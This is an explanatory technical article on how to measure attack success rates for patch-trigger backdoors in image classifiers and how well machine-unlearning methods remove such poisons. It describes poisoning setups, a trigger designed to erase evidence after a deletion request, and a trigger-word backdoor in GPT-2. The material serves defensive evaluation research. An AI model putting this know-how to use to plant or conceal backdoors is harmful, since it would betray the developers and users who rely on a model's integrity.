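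Counting test samples that already belong to the target class can inflate the attack success rate, especially when there are few classes. On CIFAR-100 the target class is 1% of the test set and adds at most one percentage point, but in a balanced two-class problem it can add up to 50. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) uses two labels in its program classification tasks and measures the rate only on test samples with the non-target label, so that it reflects the effect of the trigger and not how common the target output already is.

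A reader can often correct a published figure by solving the formula for the ASR, which gives (published rate − q × r)/(1 − q). For a published rate of 12.2% on CIFAR-10, the true ASR is between 2.4% and 3.6% if r is between 90% and 100%.

### Why the baseline rate has to be measured

Dividing the error rate by the number of wrong classes gives only the right order of magnitude. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, tried existing attacks on five algorithms that learn from mostly unlabelled images, and several of the attacks failed on CIFAR-10. One of them, DeHiB, had success rates of 0.9% to 1.2% when it had no access to the labelled data. At 90% accuracy, which one of these algorithms can reach, the estimate would be 1.1%. But other failed attacks in the same comparison had success rates from 0.0% to 2.2%. Classifiers don't spread their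 mistakes evenly, and a ship against a blue background is presumably easier to mistake for an aeroplane than a horse is.

The patch can also cause mistakes in a model that has no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues tested their clean traffic-sign network on signs with the yellow sticker, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 72.6%. Their backdoored network, trained to give a random wrong answer whenever the sticker was present, got 1.3% of the stickered signs right. The backdoor explains a drop of about 81 points, and the sticker alone explains the other eight. Nine pixels in a corner hide much less than a sticker on a sign, so a 3×3 patch should have a smaller effect, but this is a guess until someone tests a clean model on patched images.

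When the attacker has optimised the trigger, the baseline attack success rate can be far above zero. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), such triggers caused a clean model to classify up to 45.65% of images as the target class, and a backdoored model up to 98.98%. Unlearning should not be expected to reduce the backdoored model's rate to 1%, because that would also require fixing a weakness that the poisoned samples did not create.

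*Mithridates* (2023) gives two reasons for testing a trigger on an unpoisoned model before using it. The trigger may already indicate the target label, as the word "awesome" does if the attacker wants a review classifier to answer "positive". Or it may act as an adversarial patch, a pattern covering 5–10% of the input that changes an unpoisoned model's output. A plain 3×3 patch is unlikely to do either.

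The code-models study also sets a threshold for clear evidence of a backdoor. An attack's mean ASR must exceed the mean ASR of reference models trained without poisoned data by more than one standard deviation of the reference models' ASR. The same threshold can be used after unlearning to test whether a measurable effect remains.

### Definitions in published work

Many papers exclude the target class when measuring attack success rate. Shejwalkar and colleagues count only test inputs from non-target classes, and *Narcissus* (2022), on a clean-label attack, does the same for attacks with a single target. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defines the rate as the percentage of backdoor instances that the model classifies as the target label, without excluding any class. Alam and colleagues refer to triggered samples "misclassified as the target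 label". Under that wording, a correctly classified target-class image can't count as a success, but it may still be included in the denominator.

*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) divides by the whole test set but counts an image only if the model's answer changes to the target class. Images that the model already assigned to that class don't count, so even a perfect attack on CIFAR-10 scores only 90%. In the invented example, suppose the other two models also classify as "aeroplane" the 90 images that the clean model does.

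| Rule | Backdoored | Unlearned, method A | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-target images only | 98.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| All stamped images | 98.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Changed answers, divided by the whole test set | 87.3% | 1.8% | 0% |

The last rule has the baseline built in, which is an advantage, but its results are not comparable with those of the other two.

Some definitions of attack success require the target's probability to exceed a threshold. The 2017 study on targeted backdoors accepts the most probable class only if its probability exceeds 0.85, because a face recognition system should reject uncertain matches. *Explainability Matters* (2021) uses medical images that can show several conditions at once, so the model gives each condition its own probability instead of choosing one class. An attack succeeds if the target condition's probability exceeds a chosen minimum in an image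 that doesn't show that condition. A threshold lowers the ASR. After unlearning, it can hide what remains of the backdoor, because an image that the model classifies as an aeroplane with 60% confidence no longer counts as a success.

An all-to-all attack has no single target class to exclude, so all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images count toward the rate. If s(y) is the false label for class y, the attack succeeds on an image x when f(T(x)) = s(y). *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) uses this general form, which also covers the single-target attack if s(y) is always t and images of class t are excluded. In the all-to-all attack on MNIST by Gu and colleagues, the rate ranged from 99.01% for the digit 9 to 99.82% for the digit 1.

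In an all-to-all attack, the target label is the class after the true one, so the model has to recognise the object to give that label, and its errors on clean images limit the attack success rate (ASR). An all-to-all ASR of 93% on CIFAR-10 may therefore mean that the backdoor works on every image the network can classify correctly. The baseline also changes to the rate at which a clean model mislabels each class as the next.

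Attacks on one source class need two measurements. If the attacker wants only stamped ships to be classified as aeroplanes, the ASR is the share of the 1,000 stamped ships classified that way, and the same rate for stamped images from the other eight classes measures how far the backdoor has spread. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) calls this spread collateral damage and found a good deal of it in many classifiers. An unlearning test that stamped only ships would not measure it.

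ASR can also refer to a different kind of experiment. *SAGE* (2026) evaluates a defence against attacks that target one particular image and have no trigger. Its ASR is the share of trials in which the model gives that image the attacker's label, so a fall from 30% to 10% is not comparable with a change in ASR measured as a share of 9,000 images.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports accuracy on clean and triggered validation images as its main results and puts the ASR in an appendix. This order is sensible for judging a repair, because high accuracy on triggered images rules out a high ASR, but a low ASR does not guarantee high accuracy.

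### Which models to compare, and how

A test of unlearning needs at least four models, all with the same architecture and training settings:

- The clean model, trained on the untouched dataset. It supplies the baseline rate and the clean accuracy to aim for.
- The backdoored model, before unlearning. If its ASR is only 40%, a low rate afterwards is a smaller achievement. *SAGE* makes this point about an attack that was already weak without any defence.
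- A model retrained from scratch without any poisoned samples. If the experimenter overwrote images instead of adding copies, a comparison with the clean model shows what the loss of those images costs.
- The unlearned model.

When the forget set contains only some of the poisoned samples, the evaluation needs a fifth model retrained on the retain set. This model shows what exact unlearning would achieve, but its attack success rate can't be used as the baseline because its training data still contain poisoned samples.

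All of these models should classify the same stamped images, and those images must not come from the training set. A network can memorise individual training images, and some unlearning methods train on the forget set again. Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on both kinds of image after unlearning. The comparison between methods was similar on both, but accuracies were higher on the training images, so testing on those would overstate how well the unlearning worked. The experimenter should also choose the unlearning method's settings on a separate batch of stamped images. Picking the best of fifty settings on the 9,000 test images and reporting the ASR on those same images makes the result look better than it is.

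The patch has to reach the network in the same form as in training, apart from the random crops and flips, which test code leaves out. Normalisation is a common source of error. Most code rescales each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which for red in CIFAR-10 are about 0.49 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the training code stamps a white patch before this step and the test code writes the value 1 into the image after it, the red channel of the test patch corresponds to 0.74 on the original scale, or 189 out of 255. The test patch is then light grey instead of white, which may be enough to lower the ASR. If the same script tests every model, the backdoored model's low ASR reveals the error, but if a new script is used only for the unlearned model, the drop can be mistaken for successful unlearning.

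A further control is to measure success with a "wrong key", a trigger other than the attacker's, as the 2017 study on targeted backdoors did. For a 3×3 patch, this can mean stamping a different pattern in the same corner. If method A's model classifies 3% of images as "aeroplane" with the true patch and 1% with the wrong one, the true trigger accounts for the 2-point difference. If both patches give 3%, the model more likely has a general bias towards "aeroplane", which should also appear in its predictions on unstamped images.

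### How much of a difference is noise

A different set of 9,000 test images would have given a slightly different rate. For a measured rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/9,000). At p = 3% this is 0.18 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 3% ± 0.35 points. With 1,000 stamped images it would be ± 1.1 points. If the model assigns no images to the target class, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. The upper 95% limit is then roughly 3 divided by the number of images, or 0.03% for 9,000.

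By this measure, the 2-point gap between method A's model and the clean model in the invented example is too large to be explained by chance variation in the test images. But the calculation treats both models as fixed. Training again with a new random seed changes the initial weights, the batch order, the random crops and the choice of images to poison, and so produces a different model with its own ASR.

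The variation in attack success rate (ASR) between such models can be many times larger than the sampling error. In the 2019 study on detection, one group of 25 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers had an average ASR of 97.8% with a spread of ±3.5 points. Sampling error accounts for little of this spread, since the standard error at that rate is under 0.2 points for 9,000 images and about 0.5 for 1,000. The clean accuracy of the same classifiers was 91.3% with a spread of only ±0.3 points. ASR probably varies more because all the stamped images share one feature, the patch. If a network responds slightly less to the patch, many images switch together from the target class, "aeroplane", to their true class. Clean accuracy depends on many different features, whose variations partly cancel out. The variation in ASR could well be larger still after unlearning, when the response to the patch may be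 just strong enough to change how some of the images are classified.

Suppose that five complete runs of an experiment give ASRs of 1.2%, 1.9%, 3.0%, 4.1% and 9.8% after unlearning (these numbers are also invented). The mean is 4.0%. Pooling the 45,000 classifications and applying the formula would give a margin of 0.2 points, but the standard deviation between runs is 3.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points for five runs. The data therefore cannot show whether the method typically reduces ASR to a baseline of 1%. It is worth reporting all five values, because the mean alone would hide the run in which the attack still succeeded nearly 10% of the time.

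Published experiments often use few runs. *Narcissus* and Goel and colleagues, for example, each averaged results over only three. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% margin of error on the mean is about 2.5 standard deviations with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.4 with 25. Each run should repeat the whole sequence of choosing the images to poison, training the model and unlearning. Running the unlearning step five times on a single backdoored model only measures the randomness of that step. Calculating the drop in ASR within each run and then averaging the drops is also better, because otherwise a backdoor that was weak from the start would make the unlearning method look effective.

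## Unlearning when every poisoned sample is known

Unlearning is easiest when the identified fraction is 1, meaning the forget set contains every poisoned sample and the retain set contains none. Experimenters can arrange this, but developers facing a real attack can rarely identify every poisoned sample, so results from this case are close to an upper limit on what the same methods achieve in practice.

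Let θ be the model's parameters, D_r the retain set and D_f the forget set. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, where p_k is the probability of class k. The loss on an image x with label y is ℓ(x, y; θ) = −log p_y, which is zero when p_y = 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is ∇ℓ, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step.

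### Retraining and fine-tuning

Retraining discards the old parameters and repeats the original training on the retain set, from a new random start:

θ_new = the parameters that minimise the average of ℓ(x, y; θ) over D_r

No image in D_r has both the patch and a wrong label, so training on D_r never links the two. The main drawback is having to train the whole model again.

SISA, which splits the training set into shards and trains a sub-model on each, saves little time over full retraining here. In the MUBox benchmark by Li and colleagues, SISA with five shards took 96.5% as long as full retraining to forget 1,000 images. Poisoned samples that an attacker scatters at random end up in every shard, so every sub-model needs retraining. Sharding also lowered accuracy from 93.24% to 83.82% before any unlearning, because each sub-model learns from a fifth of the data.

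Fine-tuning keeps the backdoored parameters and continues training on the retain set:

θ ← θ − η × (average of ∇ℓ(x, y; θ) over D_r)

The retain set neither supports nor contradicts the backdoor rule, so training on it may not remove the rule. The network already classifies nearly all of the retain images correctly, so their gradients are small, and none of them contains the patch. In a linear model, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weight of a feature that is absent from every retain image therefore has a gradient of exactly zero and keeps its value from the poisoned training.

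Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a general version of this argument on a linear regression task. Training on clean data moved the parameters almost at right angles to the direction that would have undone the poisoning. They conclude that a gradient method needs the poisoned samples to unlearn them completely. Retraining avoids this problem because it starts from parameters that the poison never affected.

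Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, including weights that no retain image uses, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the common decay setting of 0.0005, each step shrinks a weight by 0.0005%. Ten passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 3,900 steps, which shrink the weight by 2% in total.

The traffic-sign backdoor that survived retraining on Swedish signs fits this account. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Hoang, 2025) lists a comparison figure that also fits, an ASR of about 37% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, with clean accuracy near 91%. A variant called ℓ1-sparsity addresses this weakness by removing some of the weights and then fine-tuning with a penalty on the absolute size of the rest. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so weights used only for the patch should reach zero first.

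### Gradient ascent on the forget set

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of ordinary training. Instead of lowering the loss on the poisoned samples, it raises it:

θ ← θ + η × (average of ∇ℓ(x, t; θ) over D_f)

Here t is the false label, so each step makes "aeroplane" less probable for the stamped images. These images all contain the patch, and most show different objects, so weakening the link from the patch to "aeroplane" efficiently raises the loss on all of them.

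The formula contains the false label but not the true one. For an image with label t, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is p_t − 1 for class t and p_k for every other class k. Ascent therefore lowers the score of the false label, aeroplane, by 1 − p_t and raises each other score by that class's current probability. Suppose the backdoored network gives a stamped ship the probabilities 0.980 for aeroplane, 0.012 for truck and 0.005 for ship (these numbers are invented). The truck score then rises more than twice as fast as the ship score, and once the aeroplane score has fallen far enough, the network will classify the ship as a truck. This lowers the ASR but does not raise the corrected accuracy, because the prediction is still wrong.

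If ship had been the runner-up, the same procedure would have restored the right answer. Ascent can therefore repair an image when the network's ordinary features still favour the true class despite the patch. But because every image in a standard forget set is labelled aeroplane, ascent can also raise the loss on all of them more crudely, by making the network less likely to predict "aeroplane" for any image, with or without a patch.

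Another problem is that ascent takes larger steps as the backdoor disappears, whereas ordinary training takes smaller steps as it nears its goal. At the start, when p_t is 0.980, the gradient on the aeroplane score has a magnitude of only 0.020. It grows to 0.5 at p_t = 0.5 and approaches 1 as p_t falls towards 0. The loss also has no upper limit, so ascent has no natural stopping point.

A simple classifier that Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, analyse makes the overshoot visible. They combine descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set, using an exponential loss and a penalty (λ/2)w² on each weight w. Take a single weight w that links the patch to aeroplane, and suppose that only poisoned samples have this feature. The part of the combined loss that depends on w is then

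−e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

A retrained model would set w to 0, since only the penalty would remain. But the slope of this expression, e^(−w) + λw, is positive at every w as long as λ is below about 2.7, and penalties are normally far smaller. Each descent step therefore lowers w, even after it passes zero. Below zero, the patch becomes evidence against aeroplane, and the model starts to misclassify real aeroplanes that carry the patch. An ASR that excludes the target class does not measure this damage, so stamped aeroplanes are worth testing separately.

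Mavrothalassitis and colleagues applied gradient ascent, with and without gradient descent on the retain set, to ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. For most forget sets, the methods either barely changed the model or severely damaged it. Some runs seemed to forget a set of just ten random images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which an operator doesn't know beforehand.

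Their forget sets contained clean images, for which gradient ascent is the wrong objective. A retrained model classifies an unseen photograph of a ship about as well as any test image, so a method that makes the model fail on that photograph moves it away from the retrained one. However, a retrained model should not classify a ship stamped with the trigger as "aeroplane". Ascent on relabelled poison therefore moves the model toward the retrained one at first, but the problem of where to stop is unsolved.

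### A first-order correction

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) replaces the influence of wrong samples with that of corrected ones in a single step:

θ_new = θ − τ × [Σ ∇ℓ(corrected samples; θ) − Σ ∇ℓ(poisoned samples; θ)]

The constant τ is the unlearning rate. If a poisoned sample is a stamped image of a ship labelled "aeroplane", the corrected sample can be the same stamped image labelled "ship". The first sum then moves the network towards "ship" and the second moves it away from "aeroplane". The gradients with respect to the class scores both contain the same current probabilities, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels them and leaves a push of +1 on the true class and −1 on the false one.

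| Class | Probability of the stamped ship | Push from gradient ascent | Push from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane (false label) | 0.980 | −0.020 | −1 |
| Truck | 0.012 | +0.012 | 0 |
| Ship (true label) | 0.005 | +0.005 | +1 |
| The other seven together | 0.003 | +0.003 | 0 |

These are pushes on the scores of one image. A real step changes parameters that all images share, so the scores will not move by exactly these amounts.

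If the corrected sample is the original ship without the patch, both gradients are close to zero, because the backdoored network already has low loss on the clean ship labelled "ship" and the stamped one labelled "aeroplane". The update then has almost no effect unless τ is very large. Keeping the patch and correcting the label avoids this.

The correction can also fail because it is a single straight step based on gradients at the old parameters, which describe the loss well only near those parameters. The backdoor remains if τ is too small, and the network is damaged if τ is too large. Li and colleagues used 0.04 or 0.08 to unlearn clean images but 0.00003 to remove poison, which is over a thousand times less. Poison probably needs a smaller τ because the gradients of thousands of mislabelled images are large, point in similar directions and add up. A second-order version multiplies the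 bracket by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which accounts for the curvature of the loss but takes more computation.

The original study also included a test of the correction on labels poisoned without a trigger, where the attacker swapped labels between pairs of classes such as cat and truck. No method fully removed the effect on accuracy over five runs, but the first-order step and fine-tuning gave the best balance between accuracy and computing time.

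A related method, UnrollSGD, computes the forget set's gradients at the network's initial parameters, θ_start, and adds them back to the final ones:

θ_new = θ + η × Σ ∇ℓ(x, t; θ_start), summed over D_f

The network had not yet learned the backdoor at the start of training, so these gradients are not close to zero there, unlike at the end. But they resemble the updates that taught the backdoor less as training moves further from θ_start, and the method is usually combined with some fine-tuning. Amnesiac unlearning avoids the approximation by saving the actual update from every batch that contains a sample to forget, then reversing those updates. This is impractical when poisoned samples are scattered across batches. At a poison rate of 1%, about 92% of batches of 256 images contain at least one poisoned sample, so the method would reverse nearly all of the training. It also required 428 GB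 of storage in MUBox.

### Bad Teacher and SCRUB

Two other methods use distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a_k log(a_k / b_k) measures how much two probability distributions a and b differ, and is zero when they are equal.

Bad Teacher starts the student from the backdoored model and gives it two teachers. The competent one is the backdoored model itself, with outputs g(x), and the incompetent one is an untrained network with random parameters and the same architecture, with outputs b(x). If s(x) is the student's output, training minimises

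average of KL(g(x) ‖ s(x)) over D_r + average of KL(b(x) ‖ s(x)) over D_f

A backdoored model can safely serve as the competent teacher as long as no retain image carries the patch. On stamped images, the student copies the outputs of a network that never learned to associate the patch with "aeroplane", so it should stop giving that class a probability of 98%.

Unlike ascent, this method has a definite target, which is the untrained network's output rather than the true class. If that network gives each of the ten classes 10%, training pushes the stamped ship's scores by −0.88 for aeroplane, +0.088 for truck and +0.095 for ship. A student that copied this output perfectly would also give every class 10%. Untrained networks also tend to give similar outputs for every image, and if that common output slightly favours aeroplane, the student can learn to classify stamped images as aeroplane with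 low confidence.

Unlearning can lower a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer, as MUBox shows with clean images. After Bad Teacher unlearned 1,000 images of one class, the student still assigned almost all of them to that class, but a test based on its confidence classified all 1,000 as images it had not been trained on. Similarly, if the probability of "aeroplane" for a stamped ship fell from 98% to 30%, the image would still count towards the ASR as long as no other class had a higher probability.

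SCRUB uses only the backdoored model as a teacher and alternates between two kinds of training step:

- Forgetting: raise the average of KL(g(x) ‖ s(x)) over D_f.
- Repair: lower the average of KL(g(x) ‖ s(x)) over D_r, usually with the ordinary loss on the true labels added.

On a ship image stamped with the trigger, the teacher gives "aeroplane" a probability close to 1, so the divergence is close to −log of the student's probability for aeroplane. Forgetting steps are therefore nearly the same as gradient ascent. Like gradient ascent, they don't specify which class the student should predict instead, and the loss they increase has no upper limit. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so forgetting steps hardly change it until a repair step or random variation in training makes it differ from the teacher.

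Repair protects accuracy on ordinary images. No retain image shows a ship with the patch, so repair cannot directly teach the student to classify one correctly. But it can preserve the features the student uses to recognise ships, and these may determine the prediction once the patch no longer overrides them. The patch keeps its influence if there are too few forgetting steps, but too many can teach the student to avoid predicting aeroplane whenever the patch appears.

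### The MUBox comparison

Li and colleagues ran these methods and more than a dozen others on the same kind of backdoor. They stamped a 4×4 patch in the bottom right corner of 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images to class 0 and trained a ResNet-18. They gave each method all 5,000 images as the forget set.

Most methods, including first-order correction, UnrollSGD, ℓ1-sparsity, Bad Teacher and SCRUB, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a low level and kept clean accuracy high, but five failed. Retraining gave an ASR of around 10%, or around 1% with class 0 excluded.

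| Method | What it does | Result against the patch |
|---|---|---|
| FCS | Flattens the probabilities on the forget set and separates its outputs from those on the retain set, then fine-tunes | ASR near 35%, clean accuracy kept |
| MSG | Resets the filter weights with the smallest gradients, then retrains on the retain set | High ASR |
| CT | Transposes the weights of the convolutional layers, then fine-tunes | High ASR |
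| NIU | Resets the output layer, adds noise to random layers, then fine-tunes | High ASR |
| L-CODEC | Applies a second-order update to selected parameters | ASR near 100%, clean accuracy 10% |

For FCS, excluding class 0 images would lower the ASR from 35% to about 28%, still far above any plausible baseline. The network unlearned with L-CODEC assigned practically every image to class 0, which explains both its ASR and its accuracy, since a tenth of the test images belong to that class. A reader who saw only the ASR would conclude that the backdoor was intact, not that the model was ruined. In a separate test, L-CODEC took eight times as long as retraining.

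The other four came from a 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, whose entries had to make a model forget ordinary data. As Li and colleagues describe them, CT and NIU never use the forget set. They disturb the network without targeting the patch, then fine-tune it on images without the patch, which matches the weakness that Pawelczyk and colleagues identified. This can't be the whole explanation, because ℓ1-sparsity doesn't use the forget set either and it worked. However, its penalty keeps acting on weights that training on the retain images doesn't change, while one round of noise may miss them.

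The methods ranked differently on a second attack in the same benchmark, which swapped the labels of 2,500 images between pairs of classes and used no trigger. The first-order and second-order corrections and ℓ1-sparsity restored test accuracy, but the model still gave most of the unlearned images their false labels. After MSG and CT, the model gave few of these images their false labels, but its test accuracy was lower. A network has to memorise swapped labels more or less image by image, whereas it can store a backdoor as one rule about one patch. A change in a single direction can undo that rule for thousands of images, which probably makes images with a patch easier to unlearn than the same number of images with unrelated false labels.

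The benchmark's poison rate of 10% is high, and its patch covers 16 pixels instead of nine. It reports clean accuracy and ASR but not corrected accuracy, so the successful methods may still have classified some stamped images of ships as trucks.

### A trigger designed for removal

*Injection, Attack and Erasure* describes an attacker who uses the backdoor for a while, then asks the model's owner to delete some training images, as privacy law permits, so that unlearning destroys the evidence. The attacker trains a network to generate a faint pattern across the whole image. The training simulates both poisoning and unlearning, and rewards patterns that work before the deletion and fail after it. All the poisoned images belong to class 0 and keep their correct labels, since a request to delete mislabelled images would look suspicious.

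The main experiment in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* compares this trigger with a BadNets patch and two earlier clean-label attacks, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The "first-order" method here takes a few gradient steps instead of a single corrective step.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after first-order | ASR after UnrollSGD | Clean accuracy before | After first-order | After UnrollSGD |
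|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 29.8% | 6.67% | 1.12% | 94.47% | 92.19% | 89.33% |
| Sleeper Agent | 90.26% | 57.47% | 18.57% | 93.96% | 91.89% | 83.56% |
| COMBAT | 98.53% | 45.97% | 17.56% | 94.38% | 90.38% | 82.28% |
| Optimised trigger | 98.36% | 25.12% | 4.42% | 94.34% | 90.05% | 82.93% |

The patch was a weak backdoor from the start, as one would expect when the patch is the only change to correctly labelled images. Its fall to 1.12% is therefore weak evidence of how well unlearning would remove a patch that works on 98% of images. The optimised trigger did work that well, but its designer wanted it to be removable. COMBAT, which was not designed to be removable, kept nearly half of its effect under the first-order method.

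UnrollSGD's low ASRs came with a large drop in clean accuracy. For the optimised trigger, the drop was 11.4 points, more than a model would lose by never predicting class 0. The forget set consists entirely of correctly labelled class 0 images, so pushing the network away from those labels may well have made it less likely to predict that class. That would lower the ASR without removing the trigger's influence. Per-class accuracies would show whether this happened, but the study reports only the average.

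The forget set also probably did not contain all of the poison. The study defines it as a subset of the poisoned images and removes 250 images from CIFAR-10. A poison rate of 5% means 2,500 images if it refers to the whole training set, and 250 if it refers to class 0 alone. Only the second reading would make the forget set complete, and it does not fit the other experiments. In one of them, the rate was 0.5%, which would be 25 images of class 0, fewer than the number to remove. In another, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the unlearning step removed 100 images, but 5% of a class would be at most 65, since each class has at most about 1,300 images.

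The main results therefore most likely come from unlearning a tenth of the poisoned samples. If the number removed stayed at 250 throughout, only the experiment at a 0.5% poisoning rate unlearned all of them. In that experiment, the first-order method reduced the optimised trigger's ASR from 69.73% to 5.34%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.76% to 90.81%.

### An attack success rate below 10%

Hoang's experiment is closer to an ordinary patch attack, with a white 4×4 square in the bottom right corner of 1,500 CIFAR-10 images and class 0, aeroplane, as the target. The network is small, with about 624,000 parameters. Unlearning minimises a loss with three parts:

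−α × (loss on poisoned samples) + (loss on clean samples) + β × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first part of the formula is gradient ascent, with a weight α that rises from 0.05 towards 0.20 during training. The second part protects ordinary accuracy, and the third, with β = 0.0001, keeps the parameters near their old values θ₀. Hoang calls the third part elastic weight consolidation, but that technique holds important parameters more firmly, while this formula treats all parameters alike. It therefore also resists changes to the parameters that recognise the patch. After 14 passes, three more passes on clean data repair the damage from the ascent.

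The attack success rate fell from 96.51% to 5.52%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.49% to 82.06%. This suggests that gradient ascent is usable when constrained by a loss on clean data and early stopping. Hoang did not test the parts separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

If the ASR excludes real aeroplanes, a harmless classifier with 82% accuracy would have an ASR of about 2%, and the unlearned model's 5.52% is nearly three times that. Hoang describes 5.52% as well below a random baseline of 10%, but that baseline is the rate for a model that guesses.

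If the ASR includes real aeroplanes, a rate of 5.52% is alarmingly low. Aeroplanes make up a tenth of the test images, so a classifier that recognised 82% of them would reach 8.2% through correct answers alone. A rate of 5.52% would mean that the model recognised at most 55% of the stamped aeroplanes, as could happen if the ascent had overshot. Hoang does not specify which images count and gives no results for a clean or retrained network.

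Hoang's other measure is the ratio of the heat that GradCAM assigns to the patch to the heat it assigns to the object. The ratio fell from 1.876 to 0.604 after unlearning, so the patch mattered less. Here too, the value for a clean network is missing, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.604 comes from the backdoor.

### Poisons that unlearning failed to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues also put all the poison in the forget set but concluded that none of eight methods could remove it reliably. The eight were fine-tuning with and without added noise, gradient ascent alone and combined with descent, SCRUB, training only the last layers further, retraining only the last layers, and Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation.

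None of their image poisons had a patch as a trigger. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they used three kinds:

- Witches' Brew makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that the network later misclassifies one chosen test image.
- Gradient Canceling alters training images so that the network settles on parameters with low overall accuracy.
- Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to training images. It does the network no noticeable harm, but the experimenters keep a copy of the noise and can later check whether the network's gradients still correlate with it.

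All three leave the labels unchanged. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which uses influence functions to unlearn poisons, also distinguishes Witches' Brew from attacks that change labels. The difference matters for unlearning because gradient ascent on a stamped image of a ship labelled "aeroplane" trains the network away from a wrong label, while ascent on a slightly altered image of a ship labelled "ship" trains it away from a correct one. Gradient ascent left a network poisoned by Gradient Canceling with 10% test accuracy, no better than guessing.

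These poisons also lack a common visible feature. Each image in Witches' Brew has its own perturbation, and Gaussian poisoning draws noise independently for each image, so an unlearning method has no single association to remove. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that removing such poisons required a larger shift in a simple classifier's parameters than removing the same number of random clean images. They suggest that approximate methods reach their compute limit before completing this shift. A tighter budget does not explain the disagreement with MUBox, because ℓ1-sparsity succeeded there with the same 10% budget (20 passes of fine-tuning after 200 of training).

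The two studies also judge success differently, with Pawelczyk and colleagues testing whether a method matches retraining and Li and colleagues testing whether the ASR becomes low. With 750 images poisoned by Gradient Canceling, fine-tuning raised test accuracy from 81.67% to 87.71%, and retraining reached 89.24%. A developer might accept fine-tuning as a repair because it recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy, even though it falls short of retraining. The Gaussian test is stricter still because it detects traces of the samples even when those traces don't affect any answer, and a repair can leave such traces in place.

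Their text experiment is harder to dismiss because its backdoor resembles a patch, in that all the poisoned samples share one feature and the attacker changes the expected output. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, on film reviews that paired a trigger word such as "Disney" with the attacker's answer. Unlearning used one pass over the data, compared with ten for the original fine-tuning, and no method tested removed the backdoor completely. Some of the same methods had worked against other poisons on the image classifier, so the type of model evidently matters as well as the type of poison. A shared trigger may make a backdoor easier to unlearn, but it does not guarantee that a short approximate method will succeed.

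## Unlearning when only some poisoned samples are known

A developer who inspects a random tenth of the training images should find about a tenth of the poisoned ones, an identified fraction of 0.1. The rest stay in the retain set and still pair the patch with the target class, so the developer lacks the clean retain set that most unlearning methods rely on.

### The benchmark

Goel and colleagues built a benchmark for unlearning when only some poisoned samples are known. They stamped the trigger on 500 (1%) of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, relabelled those images to class 0 and trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. They did the same with CIFAR-100 and a larger network, WideResNet-28x10. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, in steps of 10%. Their main result is the corrected accuracy on stamped test images, averaged over three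 random seeds. They also ran experiments with 100 or 1,000 poisoned images.

The forget set is always a random selection of the poisoned images. This is realistic if the developer inspects a random part of the data, but less so if a tip-off leads to a single web domain, whose images may carry only one of the attacker's patches. The benchmark also assumes that every image in the forget set is poisoned. Goel and colleagues mention clean images flagged by mistake as a complication for later work.

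The benchmark's patch may be smaller than 3×3. Goel and colleagues describe a trigger that turns 0.3% of the pixels white at the bottom right, without giving its dimensions. In a 32×32 image, 0.3% is about three of the 1,024 pixels, whereas a 3×3 patch covers 0.88%. The figure would fit a 3×3 patch if they divided its nine pixels by 3,072, the number of colour values in the image. Anyone comparing the results with those for a nine-pixel patch should check the size in the benchmark's published code.

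### Why retraining brings the backdoor back

Retraining from scratch gave the highest corrected accuracy of any method when the forget set contained all the poisoned images. With 500 poisoned images and less than 80% of them identified, retraining did not improve on the backdoored model.

When 80% of the poisoned images are known, 100 are still left in the training data, or 0.2% of it. The retrained network starts from random parameters, so none of the old backdoor remains, but these 100 images are enough to implant a new one. Goel and colleagues found similar trends when they poisoned only 100 images to begin with, and Tsipras and colleagues needed only 75 for their version of the attack.

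Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute the failure to what they call the regularity of the corrupted data, meaning how much the corrupted samples have in common. If someone gives random images random false labels, each error affects little beyond the image itself, so removing half the errors removes roughly half the damage. Stamped images all follow the same rule, which the network can learn from a few of them and then apply to every other image with the patch. Removing half the stamped images may therefore achieve almost nothing, and the improvement comes suddenly once too few are left for the network to learn the rule.

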